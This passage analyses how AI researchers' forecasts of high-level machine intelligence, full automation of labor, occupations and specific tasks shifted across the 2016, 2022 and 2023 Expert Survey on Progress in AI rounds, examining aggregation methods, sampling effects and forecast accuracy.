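| HLMI only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast reaches 80% earlier than the forecast for HLMI alone, even though half its weight comes from the question with much later dates. This happens because the median does not depend on how extreme the most pessimistic answers are. The FAOL row is meant to follow the organisers' method but gives 2110 instead of their published 2116, so even a faithful rerun may differ by a few years.

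Comparing years from different rows can give a misleading picture of how forecasts have shifted. Comparing Adamczewski's 2073 for the 2023 round with the published 2060 for HLMI in 2022 suggests that researchers' forecasts moved 13 years later. The published HLMI figures, all calculated the same way, show them moving 13 years earlier. This mistake could become easy to make, because AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future rounds. If it adopts the combined forecast as its headline, it will need to recalculate the earlier rounds in the same way. Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 answers, so the reanalysis doesn't show how large the shifts between rounds would be under the new method.

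### Why the 2016 forecast is both 2061 and 2058

Researchers have already applied two such methods to the 2016 answers. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities and found a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and got 2058.

They also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then drew a single curve from the median of all the shapes and the median of all the scales, instead of averaging the curves. For Tomas and Ines, each median is the midpoint of two values, which gives a shape of 4.5 and a scale of 7.16 years. That curve reaches 50% after about 30 years, compared with 25 years under the mean of probabilities. Averaging their two 50% years directly would give 35, and all three figures are defensible summaries of the same two opinions.

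Zhang and colleagues had planned to use the mean of probabilities. They switched to the median of parameters because of evidence that it produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. They also reanalysed the 2016 data this way, so their comparison of 2058 in 2016 with 2060 in 2019 uses the same method for both years, despite the problems with its changed definition.

AI Impacts gives a third figure for 2016. It is 2057, the median answer of the people in the fixed-probabilities format, calculated without using curves.

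| Method, 2016 answers | 10% year | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 2025 | 2061 |
| Median of gamma parameters | 2032 | 2058 |
| Median answer, fixed-probabilities format only | about 2031 | 2057 |

The methods' results differ more in the early part of the forecast. A minority who expect HLMI very soon can raise the mean probability of it by 2025 to 10% almost on their own, whereas a median gives their answers no extra weight for being far from everyone else's.

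Three years is a small difference for a forecast that reaches decades ahead, but it is larger than the shift Grace and colleagues report between 2016 and 2022, which is one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Comparing the 2016 figure from Zhang and colleagues with the 2022 figure from Grace and colleagues would instead show forecasts moving two years later, from 2058 to 2060. The 2022 figure isn't quite settled either, since AI Impacts first published it as 2059.

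We also can't correct for the method by subtracting three years. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on their 2019 answers and found that the 50% years were very close. The median of parameters gives the earlier date in the 2016 data but the later one for Tomas and Ines. The size and direction of the difference depend on how the answers are spread, so the only safe correction is to process the individual answers from every round in the same way.

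## The high-level machine intelligence question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 gave almost the same year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those surveyed in 2023 gave a year 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. Grace and colleagues report all three forecasts as averages of the curves fitted to each respondent's answers.

| Round | 50% year | 10% year | HLMI answers | Researchers contacted | Response rate |
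|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2025 | 259 | 1,634 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2029 | 461 | about 4,271 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2027 | 1,714 | 18,459 | 15% |

The 259 answers for 2016 include some that the organisers later discarded, but the 2022 and 2023 counts include only usable answers. The 2023 response rate excludes the 1,607 emails that bounced, and including them would lower it to 14%.

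The 50% year moved one year earlier over six years, then 13 years earlier in about 14 months.

The first report on the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave the 50% year as 2059. Its phrase "about eight years shorter" refers to years remaining, not calendar years. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote to their 2024 preprint that the 50% year became 2060 after small code changes and better data cleaning.

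### Why the 10% year moved later

The 2023 forecast's date for a 50% chance of HLMI is 14 years earlier than the 2016 forecast's, but its date for a 10% chance is two years later. The 10% date is later partly because HLMI had not arrived by 2023.

Treat the 2016 aggregate as one person's forecast, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. By the summer of 2022, six of the nine years to 2025 have gone by. If she spread her 10% evenly over those nine years, she put about 6.7% on dates that are now in the past. She has to share that 6.7% among the remaining possibilities, so her new probability for a later year t is:

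P(HLMI by t, given none by 2022) = (F(t) − F(2022)) / (1 − F(2022))

Her new 10% year is the year her 2016 curve reaches 16%, which is 6.7% plus a tenth of the remaining 93.3%. A straight line between her two original dates puts that at about 2030. Her new 50% year is the year the 2016 curve reaches 53.3%, which is 2064 or later.

She has learned only that HLMI doesn't exist yet, but her 10% year is now five years later. The actual 2022 figures, 2029 for a 10% chance and 2060 for a 50% chance, are both slightly earlier than hers. This rough calculation suggests that a group whose 50% year doesn't change for six years has come to expect slightly faster progress.

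The averaging method also matters. AI Impacts lists the 2016 median answers in the fixed-probabilities format, and we can compare them with the 2023 medians.

| Chance of HLMI | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2023 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 years (2031) | 5 years (2028) | 3 years earlier |
| 50% | 40 years (2056) | 20 years (2043) | 13 years earlier |
| 90% | 100 years (2116) | 50 years (2073) | 43 years earlier |

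On this measure all three dates moved earlier, including the 10% date. (AI Impacts gives 2057 for the 2016 median, presumably because it counts from the end of 2016.) The aggregate's 10% year depends heavily on the minority who expect HLMI very soon. If those people always think HLMI is about ten years away, their predicted dates move later with each survey, which moves the 10% year later too.

So the later 10% year isn't good evidence that the typical researcher had become more doubtful about the near future. The medians changed most at the far end, where researchers in 2023 were much less willing to say that HLMI might take a century.

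### Is the 13-year shift more than chance?

A different random sample of researchers would have given a slightly different 50% year, even if opinions in the field were the same. Grace and colleagues checked whether this sampling variation could explain the change between 2022 and 2023, but only for the fixed-probabilities format.

The organisers used Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. A trimmed mean is the average after dropping a set share of the answers, usually a fifth, from each end. If ten people answer 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 50, 100 and "never", and the organisers code "never" as 100,000,000 years, the ordinary mean is about ten million years. Dropping the two lowest and two highest answers gives a mean of 25 years.

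The test divides the difference between the two trimmed means by its standard error:

T = (m₂₀₂₂ − m₂₀₂₃) / √(d₂₀₂₂ + d₂₀₂₃)

Here m is the trimmed mean for a round and d is the square of its standard error. The difference was 12.5 years and T was 4.96, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 years. The 95% confidence interval is 7.6 to 17.4 years. Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version of the test, which resamples the actual answers many times instead of assuming that they follow a particular distribution. They reported p = 0.0001, which means that chance alone would very rarely produce a difference this large.

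The 12.5-year shift is measured in years from the day of the survey, since Grace and colleagues describe the tested quantity as the predicted time until a 50% chance. About 1.3 years passed between the two rounds, so the shift in calendar years is closer to 11, with an interval of roughly 6 to 16, still far from zero.

The test doesn't cover the half of the sample that answered in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues point out that even this half's 2023 forecast, 2057, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 2060. The fixed-years format gave later dates than the combined forecast in 2022, so the shift within that format must have been larger than three years. Both halves of the sample moved toward earlier dates, but only one has a published margin of error.

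Grace and colleagues report no equivalent test for 2016 to 2022, but their result for 2022 to 2023 allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. That result had a standard error of 2.5 years, based on about 230 answers in 2022 and 875 in 2023. The 2016 survey had only about 130 answers in this format. If those were about as spread out as the later ones, the standard error for 2016 to 2022 would be nearly four years, and the 95% interval would extend about seven years either side of the estimate.

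The one-year move could therefore reflect a real shift of several years in either direction. Forecasts may have stayed flat until 2022 and then jumped, or moved five years earlier by 2022 and another nine by 2023. The surveys also don't track opinion in the years between them. The 49 researchers who answered again in 2019 gave later dates than before, so opinion might have moved later and then come back.

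### Did different researchers answer?

Yuen's test accounts for random variation, but it doesn't rule out that the organisers drew their 2023 sample from a group that had always expected HLMI sooner. The most obvious difference in sampling is that they invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two.

To check whether adding venues had changed the forecast, Grace and colleagues split the 2023 respondents into two groups. About 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, and the rest had published only at the added venues. The two groups' 50% years differed by 0.25 years. Since the second group made up about 42% of the sample, including it changed the overall forecast by only about a tenth of a year.

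A growing field might also contain more newcomers, who could be more excited about recent progress. Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between HLMI forecasts and either citation counts or time spent in the field. But they compared quarters of the respondents, each with only 36 to 65 people, so they could easily have missed differences of several years. The evidence on venues is better because it uses the whole sample.

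Where researchers studied makes a clearer difference. In 2023, those who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. They made up 624 of the 1,609 respondents in the regional breakdown, or 39%. If their share had risen by 20 points since 2022, the average date would have moved by about two years:

0.20 × 11 = 2.2 years

No change in the regional mix could account for all 13 years. Even replacing a sample with nobody educated in Asia by one with nobody educated elsewhere would bring the date forward by only about 11. (This treats the aggregate as a simple average of dates, which it isn't quite, but the approximation is good enough to rule out geography as the main cause.)

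Geography is a more serious problem for the comparison between 2016 and 2022. In the 2016 round, AI Impacts found that researchers who had studied in Asia gave HLMI an even chance within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it an even chance within 74. With a 44-year gap, replacing a tenth of the sample with people from the other region could move the average by about four years, more than the one-year shift reported for the period. A modest change in who attends the conferences could have produced that shift or hidden a larger one.

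### Who chose to take part

Most of the researchers invited to each round did not respond. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post summarizing the 2023 results, a reader called lilly objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

This is a reasonable objection to treating 2047 as the opinion of the whole field, but a weaker one to the 13-year shift. If unworried researchers ignored the survey equally often in 2022 and 2023, both forecasts would be off in the same direction, and much of the error would cancel in the difference between them. The pattern of who answers would have to change between rounds to produce a false shift.

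The overall response rate fell only slightly, from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023. If the only change in who responded was that two in every seventeen people stopped answering, their dates would have had to be about 110 years later than everyone else's for their absence to bring the average forward by 13 years. But the mix of respondents could have changed more than the response rate suggests, if one kind of researcher dropped out and another kind joined.

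If the mix of respondents changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, payment is the most likely cause. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly picked two pilot groups of 1,003 email addresses each, and offered one group $50 and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. AI Impacts mentions no reward in its account of the 2022 method, so payment may have been new in 2023.

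Payment should attract people with little interest in the subject, which is why the organisers offered it. It is less clear whether those people expect HLMI sooner or later than enthusiasts do. The pilot could in principle answer this, because it offered payment to people chosen at random. Grace and colleagues report the offer's effect on response rates but do not compare the two groups' forecasts. At ordinary response rates, each group would contain perhaps a hundred HLMI forecasts or fewer, so only a large difference would be detectable.

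Other evidence suggests that an influx of people preoccupied with advanced AI did not cause the shift to an earlier date. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. If lilly's objection explained the shift, more worried researchers would have joined the sample and that share should have risen, although opinions on this question may also have changed.

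In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. If the later samples had been full of new enthusiasts, these figures would probably have risen too.

In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if that group expected HLMI 20 years sooner than everyone else, it would bring the average forward by only about a year and a half. But the 7.6% excludes people who had thought about the question "a lot", so some of the other respondents may also have had a prior interest. The invitation described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, but it linked to earlier rounds of the survey, so curious recipients could have looked up what the questions were about.

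Grace and colleagues went on to compare 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who did not, using public information:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, although they were only about a tenth of either group.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

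Most of these traits had no significant association with forecasts for HLMI. Researchers in Asia were underrepresented, which probably made the published date slightly too late, by less than a year if the 11-year difference applies to them. This kind of comparison can detect only biases related to traits visible on a researcher's web page. Two machine learning professors of the same age in the same country can disagree about HLMI by fifty years, and one may be more likely to answer the survey.

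The share of respondents who finished the questionnaire also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. Most of those who stopped early did so after the relevant questions, and in both rounds about 90% of respondents gave a usable forecast for either HLMI or FAOL.

### The earlier comparison has fewer checks

The 2016 and 2022 rounds look easier to compare because the organisers invited authors from the same two conferences, but the pool of eligible authors had grown about fivefold. The organisers contacted 1,634 authors in 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, and about 4,271 in 2022, which was half of those eligible. The other half were set aside for another survey. At least four in five of the researchers eligible in 2022 therefore could not have been in the 2016 group.

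Grace and colleagues provide a significance test for the change from 2022 to 2023 and compare authors from the old and new venues. For the change from 2016 to 2022, they provide no significance test or comparison of established authors with newcomers. These checks matter more for the earlier period because the reported shift is so small. An error of three years could reverse its direction, but would hardly change the conclusion that forecasts moved earlier after 2022.

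As a stronger check, AI Impacts recontacted everyone in 2022 who had completed the 2016 survey or the reworded 2019 one, and asked each person the same questions as before. This "matched panel" would show how individuals had changed their minds, unaffected by growth in the field. AI Impacts' report on the 2022 round describes the panel but gives no results from it.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the question of cause

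OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four months after the 2022 round closed, and GPT-4 the following March. The checks on the sample make it likely that researchers' opinions really did change at some point in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the timing of the two releases makes them a plausible cause.

The surveys can't show which event was responsible. Grace and colleagues list several others from the same period, including new chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Researchers may have revised their forecasts because they had tested GPT-4, because well-known colleagues had signed a letter, or because their own field suddenly had much more money, and any of these reasons would produce the same earlier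 date in October 2023.

Another ESPAI question gives a small reason to doubt that most researchers moved their dates because they saw progress accelerate in their own work. Respondents say whether their area of AI progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. The share who chose the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If acceleration in their own work explained the change, we might expect a bigger rise after 2022 and a 2023 figure above the 2016 one. They may instead have been reacting to a few striking systems built by other people. However, the median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so the "second half" covers about two and a half years and would blur a sudden change in the final year.

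A survey that is open when a major system appears can give better evidence of whether that system changed forecasts. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, during which OpenAI announced its o3 model. The organisers could compare forecasts made shortly before and shortly after the announcement, when little else had changed. Neither ESPAI round allows this comparison for ChatGPT or GPT-4, because one closed months before both releases and the other opened months after them.

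Researchers may also have come to read the same words differently. HLMI includes physical tasks, and the blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the definition "a very high bar". The forecast for HLMI moved by 13 years, even though progress in chatbots is not obviously evidence that a robot will soon be able to wire a house.

Grace and colleagues suspect, from testing the questions, that some people picture physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. If so, a respondent in 2016 may have imagined a broad mix of human activities, while one in 2023 may have thought first of writing, coding and answering questions, because chatbots had just become good at those. The 2023 respondent would give an earlier date even if both had the same beliefs about robots, so forecasts could move between surveys because people interpret the same wording differently.

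This could explain part of the shift but probably not all of it, because the FAOL forecast also moved to an earlier date, and its respondents had just been asked about surgeons and truck drivers. The organisers could test the idea by asking respondents which task they expect machines to master last, as they already do with occupations.

### What has happened since October 2023

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the 2024 round under a headline that calls advanced AI "sooner than we thought". It gives no 50% year for HLMI, so it can't extend the series by itself. It also calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

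The headline suggests that forecasts moved earlier again, but it doesn't show by how much or on which question. Because AI Impacts planned to switch to Adamczewski's code, readers would need to check that a 2024 figure comes from the HLMI question alone and from the mean of the respondents' curves before comparing it with 2047.

Until then, the comparable series ends in October 2023, so it does not show what researchers think in December 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, still cites 2047 among its main results from expert surveys.

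Several newer results resemble updates to the series but differ from it in important ways. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group who forecast HLMI under nearly the same definition, half of whom expected it by 2030. They appear to be the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey, and they had chosen to take part in a forecasting exercise about AI. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in the field, mostly five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, whereas 38% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave at least 10%. The two groups probably disagreed already, so the 17-year gap between 2030 and the 2023 ESPAI's 2047 may not show a shift in forecasts.

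The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and other experts, along with people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave 2050 as the year for AGI. A reader might make the opposite mistake with this figure and conclude that experts' forecasts had moved three years later since 2023.

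Some conditions in the panel's question make its AGI easier to reach than HLMI. The system has to outperform strong professionals only at non-physical work, on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, and it may cost up to five times as much as a person. Two other conditions make it harder to reach: the system must be commercially available, and more than half of the panel must agree that it counts.

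The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The panel's medians put 50% at 2050 and 75% at 2065, so this happens around 2057. The ESPAI forecast includes people who say "never", so 2057 is a fairer figure than 2050 to compare with its 2047, but the definitions and the experts still differ.

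*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on another new survey of AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. This finding is about policy, and a researcher could hold that view whether they expected HLMI in 2030 or 2080.

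## The same surveys' questions about occupations and single tasks

If researchers came to expect faster progress in general, the questionnaire's other forecasts should have moved with the HLMI forecast. The ESPAI organisers have also asked in every round about full automation of labor, four named occupations and 32 single tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, most of these forecasts moved earlier, as the HLMI forecast did, though by very different amounts. Since 2016, however, most of the task forecasts that the organisers compared have moved later.

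### Full automation of labor

| Round | 10% year | 50% year | FAOL answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2036 | 2138 (or 2136) | 97 |
| 2022 | 2050 | 2164 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

The 50% year moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, for a net move of 22 years earlier over the seven years. The 10% year ended one year later than it began. Over the same period, the 50% year for HLMI also moved earlier, by 14 years, and its 10% year moved two years later.

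Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 in the fixed-probabilities format, using Yuen's test as they did for HLMI. The trimmed mean wait fell by 37.5 years, with a 95% interval of 13 to 62 years (p = 0.0052). The fall is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

Much of the difference between the FAOL and HLMI shifts arises because FAOL forecasts are longer, so the same proportional change moves them by more years. The 2016 medians for FAOL that AI Impacts lists in this format were 50, 90 and 200 years. People use round numbers when they forecast that far ahead, and someone who goes from 100 years to 50 moves their date by 50 years. Halving a 40-year HLMI forecast moves it by only 20.

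Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast waits for FAOL and HLMI shrank by nearly the same proportion. The wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93, and the wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24.

Sampling error is also larger when the forecast waits are long. The 37.5-year difference has a standard error of about 13 years, five times the standard error for HLMI. Grace and colleagues report no test for 2016 to 2022, when the samples were much smaller. If the 2016 answers were about as spread out as the later ones, the margin of error for that comparison would be roughly 40 years either way. The 26-year move later between 2016 and 2022 could easily be noise, and so could the 22-year move earlier between 2016 and 2023, which leaves the change from 2022 to 2023 as the only clear one.

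The choice of venues also matters more for FAOL than for HLMI. In 2023, authors from the original conferences and authors from the added venues gave almost the same year for a 50% chance of HLMI, but Grace and colleagues found that their forecasts for FAOL were 6.3 years apart.

### Truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers

The same people who forecast FAOL also made the occupation forecasts. The table shows the change in the trimmed mean wait until there is a 50% chance, again only for the fixed-probabilities format.

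| Occupation | Change in wait, 2022 to 2023 | 95% interval | Approximate shift in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 0.1 years longer | 2.7 longer to 2.4 shorter | 1 year later |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years shorter | 1.0 to 5.9 shorter | 2 years earlier |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years shorter | 0.3 to 11.6 shorter | 5 years earlier |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years shorter | 8.6 to 35.1 shorter | 21 years earlier |
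| The respondent's own choice of last occupation | 31.7 years shorter | 4.5 to 59.0 shorter | 30 years earlier |

The last column subtracts the 1.3 years that passed between the rounds. The intervals for retail salesperson and surgeon then include zero, so AI researcher is the only named occupation whose forecast date clearly moved earlier. AI Impacts puts that move at 25 years when both formats are combined.

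The forecast for truck driving didn't clearly move in either direction. Grace and colleagues found that all four occupations, including truck driver, moved earlier in the combined forecast, but in the half of the sample they tested, the wait for truck driver stayed the same and the date moved about a year later. The short wait can't fully explain the lack of change. In 2016 the wait for truck drivers was around ten years. If it was similar in 2022, shortening it by a third, as happened for HLMI, would have removed more than three years, which is outside the interval. Researchers seem to have changed their forecasts for their own job but not for truck driving.

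The question about the last occupation has kept its wording, but each respondent chooses the job, so the mix of jobs can change between surveys. In 2023 the most common choices were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). If fewer people had picked surgeons and more had picked programmers than in 2022, the average date could have changed even if nobody had changed their mind about either job.

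The forecast for AI researchers is earlier than it was in 2016, but the other three are later. The 2016 forecasts for those three, which Grace and colleagues published in 2017, were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons.

### Thirty-two tasks

For the single tasks, the organisers ask when each will be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab with ample resources could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any lab wants to. The tasks range from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and each respondent forecasts four, picked at random.

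All 32 task descriptions were worded identically in 2022 and 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the organisers made what Grace and colleagues call "minor edits" to keep the descriptions accurate. For example, they changed only the background information in the task about sorting long lists of numbers. The 2016 text noted that one type of neural network had "not been able to do this", and the later text says that the original version of it could not.

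Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. If each task were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The average shift, 1.0 year earlier, is better evidence that the forecasts moved earlier. Grace and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.18 years, but their standard deviation of 2.0 years across 32 tasks implies about 0.35. Even with the larger figure, the average is nearly three standard errors from zero.

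The forecast dates for the tasks moved one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Because 1.3 years had passed between the surveys, the expected wait for the tasks shortened by about 2.3 years. Many of them had been forecast to be about six or seven years away, so this cut their wait by roughly a third. The waits for the tasks, HLMI and FAOL may all have shrunk by much the same proportion.

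The evidence for single tasks is thin. In the fixed-probabilities format, the wait became significantly shorter for seven of the 32 tasks (p < 0.05), and chance alone would produce one or two such results. After subtracting the 1.3 years, only the date for writing a *New York Times* bestseller clearly moved earlier. Its wait fell by 6.1 years, with an interval of 2.4 to 9.7. For the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, the wait for AI to match the best entrants fell by 2.9 years, but the interval runs from 4.9 years longer to 10.8 years shorter.

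Still, five of the seven tasks involve language: translating speech, transcribing it, writing a bestseller, answering open-ended factual questions and answering questions that have no settled answer. The other two are making video from a new angle and outrunning people with a two-legged robot. The predicted waits for StarCraft, Atari games and Lego assembly did not shorten. We would expect this pattern if researchers were reacting to chatbots.

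Since 2016, the forecasts have mostly moved in the opposite direction. Grace and colleagues report that of 18 tasks "asked in 2016", 3 moved earlier and 15 moved later. The organisers actually asked about all 32 tasks in 2016. The 18 are probably those in the main chart of the 2017 paper, which shows 18 tasks chosen because a short label could describe them accurately. That choice didn't depend on the forecasts, so it shouldn't bias the count much.

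The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the 2016 and 2022 answers for all 32 tasks, using the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format. The forecasts moved later for 27 tasks and earlier for 5. The forecast for the median task moved three years later over the six years between the surveys.

### Why near dates slipped while distant ones came closer

Measuring each forecast in years from its survey removes most of an apparent contradiction: researchers seem to have become more optimistic about machines doing everything but more pessimistic about machines doing particular things.

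The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 24 in the 2023 survey, or 53% of the original. With every wait cut by the same proportion, a milestone's date would have moved earlier only if its wait shrank by more than the seven years between the surveys.

| Wait in 2016 | 50% year, 2016 | Wait in 2023 after the same cut | 50% year, 2023 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 2024 | 4 years | 2027 | 3 years later |
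| 15 years | 2031 | 8 years | 2031 | none |
| 34 years | 2050 | 18 years | 2041 | 9 years earlier |
| 45 years (HLMI) | 2061 | 24 years | 2047 | 14 years earlier |

If one change of opinion applied evenly to all the forecasts, dates 15 years away would stay the same, nearer dates would move later, and more distant dates would move earlier.

The 18 tasks fit this rule well. In 2016 only four had forecast waits longer than 15 years: proving publishable theorems (43 years), the Putnam (34), the bestseller (33), and beating the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played (18). The forecasts for the first three are the ones that moved earlier. Go is the only task that doesn't fit the rule, which predicts a shift of just one year for it.

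Surgeons are a bigger exception. In 2016, researchers expected AI to be able to do surgeons' work in 37 years, so the forecast date should have come about ten years closer, but it moved later. Researchers may really have become more doubtful about that job.

The rule describes the pattern but doesn't explain why the short waits didn't shrink faster. Part of the reason is that some predicted dates passed before machines could do the tasks. In 2016 the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format gave laundry folding a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 5.5 and 90% within 10. Someone who held those beliefs and by 2022 had learned only that no machine could yet fold laundry would have to discard the 54% of her probability that covered the first six years. Dividing the remaining 46% in half puts her new 50% date about 8.6 years after 2016, roughly three years later than before, even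 though her view of robotics is the same. The actual median moved 5.5 years later, to 2027, so the missed date accounts for a little over half of the move.

Alexander suspects that habit explains a good deal of the rest. A respondent with no detailed model of a task may pick a wait that sounds right for something hard but possible, and give the same answer whenever the question is asked. Alexander compares this to Platt's Law, the joke that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. The median slip was three years, halfway between the zero it would have been if researchers had kept every date fixed and the six years if they had kept every wait fixed.

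The answers Alexander lists support this suspicion. In 2016 the median wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. In 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them, including laundry, the Putnam and playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which seem to have little in common except that they sound difficult. For eight tasks the median wait fell from ten years to five, which moved the forecast date one year later, from 2026 to 2027.

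Tasks that AI had already done add a smaller distortion. The organisers kept every task in the questionnaire whether or not they thought a machine had achieved it, and respondents cannot give a date earlier than the survey. In 2016 the median respondent expected machines to reach World Series standard at poker in 2019, and a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals that year. A perfectly informed respondent in 2022 would have answered zero years, yet in a naive comparison the forecast would still appear to have slipped from 2019 to 2022. The actual median answer in 2022 was five years, or 2027.

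Respondents might have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the task as harder than it was. Alexander checked this using five tasks that ChatGPT achieved, in the opinion of the people judging the results, a few months after the 2022 survey closed. No system had done these tasks when the respondents answered, and the median forecasts put the tasks four to ten years away. Confusion about finished tasks can't explain that, so the 2022 respondents must also have underestimated near-term progress.

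The shift for any one task since 2016 is very uncertain, because each task received only 24 to 52 answers that year, split between two formats, and about 250 in 2023. The overall direction is less uncertain. If each of 18 tasks had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as 15 to 3 would occur less than one time in a hundred.

### Checking the answers against events

Some forecasts for single tasks, unlike those for HLMI, can already be checked. Alexander graded the 2016 answers in 2023 and found no overall bias. Six tasks came earlier than the median forecast, and six came later or were overdue. The only result outside the range respondents had been 90% sure of was that AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

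The 2022 answers did far worse. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had achieved by 2023, all earlier than the 2022 median forecast. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They also predicted the order poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual one. Deciding whether AI has achieved a task takes judgement, and Alexander's decisions are not quite consistent. In the table for the 2016 answers, he marks 11 tasks as achieved, including transcribing speech and making video from a new angle, but he leaves those two blank in the table for 2022.

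Levermore (2023) independently reached a similar conclusion about the 2016 answers in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, while the forecasts implied about 9. Progress had been faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 if the task was done, 0 if not). The forecasters scored 0.19, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. That is respectable, but only slightly better than the 0.21 that someone would have scored by knowing only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be done and giving each a 31% chance. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 made the score worse, at 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the forecasts among the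 tasks at random gave 0.31, so the 2016 respondents had some idea of which tasks would come first.

Three tasks that AI has clearly done allow a direct comparison of the rounds. The achievement dates are Alexander's, and the forecasts are median answers in the fixed-probabilities format.

| Task | Achieved | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
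| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Give good answers to factual questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |

The 2016 forecasts were the closest on all three tasks. The 2023 forecasts can't be fairly compared with them, because AI had done all three tasks before that survey opened. It had also done poker before the 2022 survey, which leaves two tasks for comparing 2016 with 2022. On both, the researchers surveyed in 2022 were less accurate, despite having six more years of evidence. Their forecast for the last task was off by ten years, as ChatGPT could do it before the end of 2022.

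This doesn't prove that researchers in 2016 understood the field better. If people predict a similar number of years until a milestone whenever they are asked, one survey round will look accurate when progress happens to match that number, and the next will look wrong.

The essay forecast that Alexander calls "exactly right" also comes from only half of the people who made one. The other half answered in the fixed-years format. Their median respondent in 2016 gave the essay a 25% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20, or by 2036, which was 13 years late. The combined forecast that Grace and colleagues published, based on all 42 answers, was 2026, which was three years late.

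## Metaculus questions that ask for a date

The published ESPAI series for HLMI stops in October 2023. Metaculus' weak AGI and general AI questions have both run since 2020, so they show how forecasts moved between the survey rounds and after the last published one. But they cover a narrower event than HLMI. Each resolves when someone announces a single system that can pass four tests, none of which resembles the work people do in most jobs.

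### Two lists of four tests

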